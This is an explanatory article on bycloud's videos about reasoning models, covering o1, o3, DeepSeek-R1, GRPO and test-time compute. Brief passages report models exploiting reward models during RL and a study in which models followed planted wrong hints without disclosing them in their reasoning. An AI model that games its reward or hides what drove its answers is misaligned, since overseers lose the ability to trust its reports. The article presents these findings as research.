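# bycloud's YouTube explainers of reasoning models: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and test-time compute

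## The channel and the ideas its reasoning videos explain

bycloud is a YouTube channel that explains research in artificial intelligence, usually one paper or one new model at a time, in short videos with quick cuts and a lot of memes. Between September 2024 and May 2025 it published ten videos about reasoning models: language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The first covered OpenAI's o1, which brought the approach to wide attention. Later ones took up OpenAI's o3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and several studies of what the written working is worth. All ten together last under two hours, so they leave a great deal out. Anyone can now compare what they kept with the papers themselves and with the research that followed.

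### From deepfakes to language-model papers

bycloud's early videos are mostly about images. Those from 2020 and 2021 tend to run three to six minutes and cover one tool each, often named in square brackets at the end of the title. The tools include Wav2Lip and SimSwap, used for deepfakes (synthetic footage of real people), and StyleCLIP, which edits a face from a typed description. Other videos recommended the best software for colourising old photographs or isolating the vocals in a song. Image generators became the main subject in 2022, the year of "The Rise of AI Generated Art". In 2023 the channel covered ChatGPT and GPT-4 and started a news series, "The AI Timeline", which reached eleven numbered episodes.

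Language-model research became the channel's main subject in 2024. bycloud made videos on Mamba (a rival to the transformer, the design behind most language models), on models built from many small "experts", and on grokking, the sudden jump in performance that some networks show long after memorising their training data. The titles stayed silly, such as "Mamba Architecture Lobotomy Kaisen", but the videos now often ran ten to fifteen minutes. When o1 appeared, bycloud already had months of practice explaining technical papers.

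The description of *Is DeepSeek Legit?* gives the clearest view of how bycloud puts a video together. It has timed chapters, six links to outside sources, six to DeepSeek's own papers, a sponsor's discount code and the names of paying supporters. bycloud also links to a newsletter there and invites viewers to post sources that argue against the video. bycloud edits the videos personally.

In addition to the videos, bycloud created Find My Papers AI, a research tool that searches more than 300,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2019 and 2025. It searches by meaning rather than by exact keyword, and an average query takes less than two minutes. According to its site, the tool guards against hallucination (invented facts or references) by checking at every step that the cited papers exist, but the final stage, which generates the results, could still introduce errors. A summary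 can therefore be inaccurate even when the paper it cites is real.

### From a base model to a reasoning model

A small arithmetic problem can introduce the ideas behind the videos. Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left? Finding the answer takes a multiplication (7 × 12 = 84) and a subtraction (84 − 15 = 69).

A base model is a language model that has been through only the first and usually largest phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This training rewards likely continuations, and a correct answer is only sometimes a likely one. Given the pencil problem, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. "69" may get a decent share, but so may "84", the number of pencils before Mia gives any away, or the opening words of another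 exercise, since worksheets often have several in a row.

Answering at once is also hard because the model runs through the same fixed stack of layers for each token. If the first token has to be "69", the model must do both steps of the arithmetic in a single pass. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer, spreads the work over several passes. Once the model has written "7 × 12 = 84", those tokens become part of its input, and it can do the subtraction starting from 84.

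Researchers at Meta measured the difference while testing their own method, Coconut. The Decoder's *Coconut from Meta lets language models think without words* reports that on GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems much like Mia's, a model that wrote out its steps got 42.9 percent right, while one that didn't write them out got 16.5 percent. *Reasoning in Vectors, Not Text* explains that both were versions of GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the scores themselves are only of historical interest, but the gap is still informative because both versions started from the same model.

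For some years, users had to ask a model for a chain of thought. GZERO Media (2024), reporting on the launch of o1, described the technique as a set of instructions that got earlier models to work through a question step by step. Users could also include in the prompt a worked example that broke a problem into simpler parts, and the model would imitate it. According to the DeepLearning.AI course *Reasoning with o1*, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to break problems down without being prompted to.

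Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model makes attempts and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a higher reward. For the pencil problem the model might write eight different solutions. A short program reads the last number in each, compares it with 69, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the solutions with a 1 become more probable and the others less. In symbols, if $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $o$ for question $q$, and $r(q,o)$ is the reward, training tries to raise

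$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(q,o)\,],$$

the average reward over all the questions and all the outputs the model might give. With a reward of 1 or 0, that average is simply the share of attempts that end in the right answer.

A reward of this kind is called a verifiable reward because a mechanical check determines it, such as whether a final answer matches the correct one or a program passes its tests. No person has to grade anything, so the check can easily run millions of times. But many tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no such check, and for arithmetic the check covers only the last line. A solution that reads "7 × 12 = 86, and 86 − 15 = 69" earns the full reward because its two mistakes cancel out. The reward does not directly encourage faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought states what actually led to the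 answer.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1?* explains that RL helps much more when the base model is already strong, because a weak model hardly ever earns a reward. For example, if each attempt has a hypothetical 30 percent chance of being right, eight attempts include at least one success 94 percent of the time ($1 - 0.7^8$). If the chance is 0.1 percent, that falls to 0.8 percent, and on nearly every question the algorithm has no success to reinforce. The article also criticizes public discussion of R1 for often conflating the two phases of training. The first phase supplies most of the knowledge and skill, and RL makes the model apply them in useful ways more often.

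The results of this training still surprised people. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison (2025)), that models trained on maths and code puzzles "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to people. They learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth over it, even though the reward specifies only the answer.

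Distillation takes less compute to produce similar behaviour in a second model. A strong reasoning model writes out its solutions to the pencil problem and many others, and developers then train another model, usually a smaller one, to predict those texts token by token. The base model was trained the same way, but on different text. The smaller model doesn't have to find a correct solution by itself, which avoids the problem of missing rewards. However, it also learns any bad habits in the first model's solutions.

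### Two places to spend computation

For most of their history, language models improved because developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power. TDWI's *What Is Test-Time Compute?* (2026) describes test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a question, as a different way to improve models.

As a rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ parameters (weights) on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and producing $T$ tokens takes roughly $2NT$. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A 25-token solution to the pencil problem takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$, so the model could write 120 billion such solutions before matching the computation used in training. If each answer needs a chain of thought 10,000 tokens long, that number drops to 300 million. A popular service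 could produce that many answers, so the research choice to use long chains also becomes a running expense.

A developer can use more test-time compute by letting the model write a longer chain, or by having it write several solutions and taking the most common answer. *Reasoning with o1* reports that o1's performance rose consistently with more RL compute during training and with more time spent on each question. The RL that teaches a model to write long chains counts as training compute, even though the model produces text throughout it. Test-time compute includes only the chains the model writes for users afterwards. Test-time training, the subject of an earlier bycloud video, is a separate technique in which part of the model keeps learning while it is in use.

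The word "reasoning" has been in dispute from the start. In the week of o1's launch, GZERO Media asked whether it was marketing language for more sophisticated pattern-matching. IBM's *What is a reasoning model?* says such models are trained to "show their work", and warns against taking phrases like "thought process" literally. Sceptics who expected the method to fail on hard problems now have a much weaker case. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026, though the essay considers the science far from settled. A correct proof shows that the model can do the mathematics, but not whether the text written along the way accurately describes how the model got there, which is now the more interesting question.

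### The ten videos

bycloud's list of uploads gives the order of the videos without their dates, but a video about a model cannot be older than the model's announcement. OpenAI unveiled o1 in September 2024. It announced the first o3 results on 20 December, the date of Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a date that opens *OpenAI is Not God*, another channel's documentary about the company. For the remaining four videos the neighbours in the list help: the Meta video comes after one on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in late February 2025, and the one about "yapping" comes after a video on GPT-4.1, released that April.

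| Video | Length | Earliest possible date | Main model or paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is This GPT-5? OpenAI o1 Full Breakdown | 6:13 | September 2024 | OpenAI o1 |
| OpenAI o1's New Paradigm: Test-Time Compute Explained | 15:44 | September 2024 | OpenAI o1 and test-time compute |
| Open Source "Thinking" Models Are Catching Up To OpenAI o1 Already... | 10:19 | September 2024 | Open rivals to o1, unnamed in the title |
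| o3: Smartest & Most Expensive AI Ever… With A Catch | 12:40 | 20 December 2024 | OpenAI o3 |
| A Slightly Technical Breakdown of DeepSeek-R1 | 11:38 | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Is DeepSeek Legit? Breaking Down All Major Allegations | 18:41 | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and four earlier DeepSeek papers |
| Meta's Reasoning AI Model... Reasons Without Using Words? | 10:39 | Late February 2025 | Probably Coconut |
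| Anthropic found a "terrifying" consequence of adding reasoning to AI | 6:53 | Late February 2025 | An Anthropic study, unnamed in the title |
| how to deal with reasoning AIs that just can't stop yapping | 9:23 | April 2025 | Overlong chains of thought |
| Anthropic Just Proved Reasoning AIs Would Silently Cheat | 10:22 | April 2025 | Probably Anthropic's study of concealed hints |

The two entries marked "probably" are inferences from the titles. Coconut is a Meta method that replaces written steps with the model's internal vectors, which fits "Without Using Words". The last title matches an Anthropic study, covered by TechSpot, in which models followed incorrect hints to wrong answers and rarely mentioned the hints in their explanations.

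The table leaves out bycloud's reviews of other reasoning models from the same months, such as Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their titles present them as product reviews. digifella's *bycloud*, a wiki page about the channel, lists a later video on a related subject, evolution strategies, which can replace RL for fine-tuning a language model. In outline, the method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. Researchers had long thought it unsuitable for networks as complex as language models.

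No transcript of the ten videos has turned up. Only "Is DeepSeek Legit?" has a full description, and the other nine are known only by title and length. Mostly, then, only the claims in the titles can be tested, first against the paper or model each refers to and then against later findings. The order matters because a video can accurately describe a paper that later research overturns, which is a different fault from getting the paper wrong.

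## OpenAI o1 and o3: the videos on test-time compute

bycloud's first video on reasoning models asked in its title whether o1 was GPT-5. It wasn't: OpenAI had restarted its numbering at 1 for the new series, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But in September 2024 most people expected OpenAI's next big advance to be a bigger model, so the question was a natural one. Three more videos followed by around the new year. The longest explained test-time compute and called it "OpenAI o1's New Paradigm", though its description opens with the words "What is the latest hype about", which suggests some distance from the claim. Another covered open imitations of o1, with "Thinking" in quotation marks, and the last covered o3 and its "catch".

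### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published very little about how it made o1. In the model's system card, a report on its safety, OpenAI (2024) confirms only that the RL was "large-scale". In a talk titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, three of the model's developers, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), added that o1 had also learned through RL to correct its own errors. OpenAI did not disclose the exact reward, the training data or the model's size.

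The most informative part of the launch was a pair of charts showing o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rose with RL compute in one chart and with test-time compute in the other, both plotted on logarithmic axes. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that accuracy increased at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 added 15 points, for example, the next 15 would take 100,000 tokens. OpenAI left the units off the compute axes, so outsiders couldn't work out how much compute each additional point required.

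### One long chain or many answers

The two ways to use more test-time compute are to write one longer chain or many separate solutions. In a long chain, later steps can build on earlier ones and fix their mistakes, but the user has to wait while the model writes it all. The model can write separate solutions at the same time on different machines, but none of them can build on the others.

The simplest way to choose among separate solutions is a majority vote. Suppose a model facing Mia's pencil problem answers 69, which is right, 60 percent of the time, and otherwise always stops too early and answers 84. The most common answer among 5 attempts is right 68 percent of the time, among 25 attempts 85 percent, and among 101 attempts 98 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32 percent with 5 attempts and 2 percent with 101. Real models usually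 spread their mistakes over several wrong answers, so the right one can win with much less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

This is why voting soon stops helping. After enough samples, the vote has settled on an answer to nearly every question, right or wrong, and more samples give the same result. *Introduction to o1*, a lesson in the DeepLearning.AI course on the model, cites a case in which voting raised a maths score from 33 to 50 percent, but the score levelled off before 100 samples.

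A verifier, meaning a program or second model that scores solutions, can find a correct answer even when the model rarely produces one. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N solutions and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 64 attempts contain at least one correct solution 96 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^{64}$), and a perfect verifier would find it. Good tests for a computer program are close to a perfect verifier. A learned verifier is less reliable, and a larger N gives it more chances to pick a wrong solution that happens to score well.

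*Introduction to o1* presents consensus voting as one of o1's key breakthroughs, something OpenAI taught the model to do. But OpenAI's own figures show that voting helped only a little. With one attempt per AIME problem, the older GPT-4o got about 9 percent right and o1 got 74. With a vote over 64 attempts, GPT-4o got 13 percent and o1 got 83, the two numbers the course quotes. Most of the difference between the models was already there with a single attempt, so it must have come from the training. OpenAI got o1 to 93 percent by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 solutions, but that function was an addition to the model and not part of how it normally answered.

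### What the research showed before o1

The best-known study of these trade-offs is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, which Charlie Snell of UC Berkeley and colleagues published in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. They tested how much a fixed amount of extra computation could improve a model's answer to a hard prompt. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a standard set of competition maths problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model already solved them.

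The researchers tested two methods. In the first, a process reward model (a second model that scores each step of a solution) guided a search that repeatedly kept the most promising partial solutions and had the model continue them. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers one after another. The better method depended on the difficulty of the question. Revision worked well on easier questions, where the first attempt was often nearly right, while harder ones needed more varied attempts. On easy questions, a strong search could make results worse because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring model.

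Snell and colleagues matched best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to difficulty. They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, using the same total computation for training and use combined. The small model with extra test-time compute did better on easy and medium questions, provided it didn't have to answer too many of them. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, where extra test-time compute barely helped the small one because a verifier can't select a correct solution if the model almost never produces one.

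The fourfold saving in compute is slightly overstated, because the researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each question to measure its difficulty and didn't count the compute this took. A real system would need a way to tell which questions are hard using much less compute.

Engineers at the AI company Hugging Face tried a similar approach on open models in December 2024. *Scaling test-time compute* describes how they started with Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, for which Meta had reported a score of 30.6 percent on the same kind of maths problems. Their first prompt gave a far worse result, and they reached Meta's score only after copying Meta's prompt. With enough search, the small model outperformed one with 8 billion parameters. But the process reward model guiding the search also had 8 billion parameters, so it may have held most of the system's knowledge.

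In both projects, a program outside the model managed the extra computation, whereas o1 learned to use it within its own chain of thought. Someone who came to o1 from these studies would have understood why more computation helps, but could easily have misunderstood what OpenAI had built.

### How people thought o1 worked

In late 2024 there were three main guesses about how o1 worked. The first was that OpenAI used a process reward model to reward o1 for each good step. This was plausible because OpenAI had trained such a model in 2023 on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, and it picked out correct maths solutions better than majority voting did.

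Another popular guess was tree search, in which a program explores several possible next steps, scores where each one leads, and spends more effort on the promising branches. The explainer *OpenAI o1* compares the model to AlphaGo, the Go program that chose its moves this way, and describes o1 as simulating various strategies before answering. In December 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below, thought o3 probably searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps much as DeepMind's game-playing programs searched through moves.

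The third and simplest guess was that OpenAI used plain RL on long chains of thought, with a reward for the result and no search. The evidence since then favours it. In January 2025 DeepSeek matched o1 with rewards based mainly on the final answer, and reported that its trials of process rewards and tree search had failed. This shows that the simple method was enough, though OpenAI could still have used a more complicated one.

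*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by Ahmed El-Kishky and other OpenAI researchers, reports similar evidence from programming contests. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the researchers built a system around a version of o1. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, then grouped and ranked them to choose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points. o3 later scored about 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, with the same limit on submissions and without the hand-designed selection strategy. It had learned to do much of the engineers' work itself, for example by checking its answers against the output of a slow but simple program it had written.

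None of bycloud's four titles names a mechanism, so they don't indicate which guess the videos favoured. A video from those months that described o1 as a tree search would have been repeating a theory that was respectable at the time but now looks wrong.

### Was it a new paradigm?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, traces the idea of spending more computation on an answer back to ensembles, in which several models answer the same question and a program combines their outputs. He says OpenAI's charts made the idea popular again.

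Games provide a closer precedent. Slides from a Stanford (2026) course describe a 2015 match in which Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (a standard bet) per 100 hands. For years, researchers had mostly improved such programs by making them larger. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm then gave a new program time to plan during the hand, and in 2017 it beat professionals. The slides also cite the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which needed search during play to reach superhuman strength. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1.

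Poker and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, though, and each program could play only its own game. With o1, OpenAI got a similar benefit from a general language model that planned in ordinary text. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with o1's researchers, called the result a new dimension for improving AI. ARC Prize was less convinced at first. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published a day after the launch, carried the line "New ideas still needed." o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released first, had scored about 21 percent on ARC Prize's public puzzles, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been trained to plan this way and answered far faster.

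"New paradigm" has held up well as a description of how companies build models, but less well as a claim about the idea's origin. In August 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opened by stating as an established fact that extra test-time compute helps on hard problems.

### Did open models catch up?

The video on open models appeared before the one on o3, and its most likely subjects are several Chinese models released in late November 2024. VentureBeat's *OpenAI faces critical test as Chinese models close the gap* names three released within days of each other: a preview of DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Marco-o1, and a model from the research group OpenMMLab. Alibaba's Qwen team also released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ that month. bycloud was right, but early. The new models rivaled o1-preview, and OpenAI had already announced better results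 for the full o1. DeepSeek's preview also wasn't open yet, since people could use it on a website but couldn't download it.

The imitations differed considerably. Alibaba's Marco-o1 included a tree search, which was one theory of how o1 worked. Sky-T1, from the NovaSky group, used distillation. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the group collected solutions from QwQ, threw out those with a wrong answer or failing code, and trained an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the rest. NovaSky later made a version that gave shorter responses to simple questions, partly by training it on shorter responses that were still correct.

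The title became much more accurate within weeks. DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025, and the paper's abstract, quoted in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, reported results comparable to o1's December version. In March the Qwen team reported similar performance from the finished QwQ-32B. Willison points out in *QwQ-32B* that this model is tiny compared with R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Willison (2025) writes in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that by November the Chinese company Moonshot was reporting that a system anyone could download had the best scores of any model on several benchmarks.

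Benchmarks probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That's an exaggeration, but they also identify a real change. They judge the open models of summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, looks at human preference ratings and finds that open models have repeatedly drawn level with closed ones without ever taking a clear lead. Open models have been catching up for two years, but have stayed level only for short periods. In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones on sale, and further behind the stronger models that the leading laboratories haven't released.

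### o3 and its catch

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and its scores made bycloud's word for it, "smartest", reasonable that week. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* lists a Codeforces rating that would make o3 the world's 175th-best competitive programmer, and a score of 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours.

o3's result on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles whose rules must be worked out from a few examples, got the most attention. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that scores had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. He called o3's result a "step-function increase" in what AI could do. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried o3 at two levels of computation, on a partly secret set of puzzles and on a public set of 400.

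| Setting | Partly secret set | Public set | Relative compute | Cost of the public run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | 82.8% | 1 | $6,677 |
| High compute | 87.5% | 91.5% | About 172 | Undisclosed |

The cheaper run cost about $17 per puzzle, based on the total Willison reports. If cost rose in line with computation, the larger run cost about $2,900 per puzzle, or well over a million dollars for the public set. On the partly secret set, using 172 times the computation raised the score by about 12 points. The extra computation went mainly to more attempts, with o3 making 6 per puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the larger one. The 87.5 percent score therefore depends on a very large number of samples, which a customer asking one question would not have got. Similarly, o3 reached 25 percent on FrontierMath only when OpenAI took the most common of many answers, and OpenAI's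 chart showed a lower score for single attempts.

The catch bycloud had in mind was probably cost, given the words "Most Expensive" in the title. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relayed two others in *o3 Oh My*. ARC Prize had noted that the high-compute run was not eligible for its public leaderboard, and Chollet had remarked that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI had also trained the system on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were different, but it makes o3 harder to compare with models that had not trained on them.

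A bigger problem emerged only in April 2025, when OpenAI released a different o3 from the one it had previewed. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* (2025) stresses that the new model could combine all of ChatGPT's tools, including web search. In an analysis published on 22 April, ARC Prize reported that the released o3 scored 53 percent on the partly secret puzzles at medium effort and 41 percent at low effort. OpenAI confirmed that this model used less computation than the preview, was tuned for chat and products, and had not been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI measured about 10 percent, though with a different selection of problems and probably much less computation. bycloud made the video before any of this was known, and a warning about cost alone turned out to be insufficient.

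Prices then fell quickly. In March 2025 OpenAI had begun selling developers o1-pro, a version of o1 that used more computation, for $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. Willison notes that this was ten times the price of o1. At that rate, a 10,000-token chain of thought cost $6. In June OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent. Willison quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that the model's weights were the same.

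The cost of reaching o3's best ARC-AGI score has fallen much further. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize estimated the high-compute o3 preview's cost at about $4,500 per puzzle, more than the simple estimate above, so the cost fell nearly 400-fold in a year. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that a single benchmark number doesn't show such differences, and that developers should publish performance as a curve against computation.

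## DeepSeek-R1: the training recipe and the allegations

DeepSeek published R1's reward, training algorithm and order of training steps, details that OpenAI had withheld for o1. bycloud covered the method in "A Slightly Technical Breakdown of DeepSeek-R1". "Is DeepSeek Legit? Breaking Down All Major Allegations" responded to the accusations that followed the release. Another video covered DeepSeek's Open Source Week in February 2025, when the company released some of the software it uses to train and run its models.

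The description of the R1 video opens by promoting a competing reasoning model, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, inviting viewers to try it and read its paper. The line is preserved on an aggregator page, *A Slightly Technical Breakdown Of Deepseek R1*. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports 77.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, so two Chinese companies reached roughly o1's level in the same month.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Haowei Zhang and colleagues, describes how the researchers applied RL to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without first training it on worked solutions. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

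At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A program rewarded each answer for accuracy and for using the tags. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no easy way to check them. They also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model in long training tends to find wrong answers that such a judge scores highly.

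In the revised paper, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent for single attempts, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote. The single-attempt figure was 71.0 percent in the January 2025 version, which was available when R1 came out.

### How GRPO scores an answer

The RL algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, its score, called the advantage, is

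$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model answers Mia's pencil problem four times, with 69, 84, 84 and 72. Only 69 is right, so the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the response that ended in 69 more probable and the other three responses less probable. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

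To keep the updates stable, GRPO compares the probability of each answer under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. If $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the two, training tries to raise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. "Clip" means that a ratio outside the two limits counts as the nearest limit, so making a good answer more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable earns nothing extra. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round of RL, which is very loose. It also replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it started.

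The older algorithm PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That is difficult when the model writing the answer may later reverse what it has written. In a test on maths problems, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore needing less memory and less tuning.

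### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it often ignored formatting instructions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

1. **Cold start.** The researchers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on them.
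2. **RL on reasoning.** This used the same kind of checks as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. **Filtered fine-tuning.** The resulting model wrote many solutions, and the researchers kept about 600,000 correct, readable ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. **Final RL.** This combined the mechanical checks with reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

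DeepSeek says that for the third stage it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it. R1 therefore inherited the RL model's gains by training on solutions that model had written, much as in distillation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) instead describes the third stage as further training of the model from the second.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
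|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After filtered fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at competition maths, and most of the later work went into recovering that loss. R1 scored only two points above R1-Zero on the AIME and nine points below it on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Its big gains were in programming and the quality of its ordinary answers.

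In the final stage, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training, the model learned to get higher scores from the reward model without getting better. In one trial, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, and o1 scored 79.2. Some of those problems might have leaked into the training data, so the 2025 competition, held after R1's training, is a fairer test. R1 scored 75 percent on it and o1 scored 80, according to the supplement to the paper's Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

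### Small models and failed attempts

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, without RL. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3 percent. To test whether RL could have done as well, the researchers ran more than 10,000 steps of it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model scored 47.0 percent, while the same base model trained on R1's solutions, a cheaper method called distillation, scored 72.6 percent.

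DeepSeek tried two of the methods that many people guessed were behind o1, process reward models and tree search, and reported both as failures. The process reward model ran into trouble because general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step, and because it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model. Tree search failed because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, where each position has a limited number of legal moves. When the researchers capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they couldn't train a good enough model to guide it. They added that neither failure proves the methods can't work.

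### Where the reasoning came from

An early version of R1-Zero stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek presented the passage as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. That became the popular account of R1, and *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) also describes the reasoning as emerging from large-scale RL.

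DeepSeek's word counts partly fit this account. The Nature supplement shows that "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change. The higher limit may also explain some of the apparently sudden change in behaviour.

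Base models also wrote such passages before any RL. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it stopped to reconsider its work, sometimes with the word "aha". Answers with such self-correction weren't reliably more accurate. The researchers also found a flaw in a common version of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so wrong answers tend to grow longer, which makes length weak evidence of better thinking.

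DeepSeek has since conceded much of this. In the supplement, it acknowledges that V3-Base had seen a large amount of reasoning text, so the model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. It also attributes the released R1's vivid, first-person style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", meaning the rewritten examples in the cold start. The "hmm" and "wait" that viewers saw in R1's output were therefore partly the work of human annotators.

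In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems on 10 percent of its attempts, while an RL-trained version always solves six of them and never the other four. With one attempt per problem, the RL version scores 60 percent and the base model 10 percent. With 64 attempts, the base model scores almost 100 percent ($1 - 0.9^{64}$) and the RL version still scores 60. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in maths, programming and visual problems. They concluded that RL had mostly made existing solutions more likely and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

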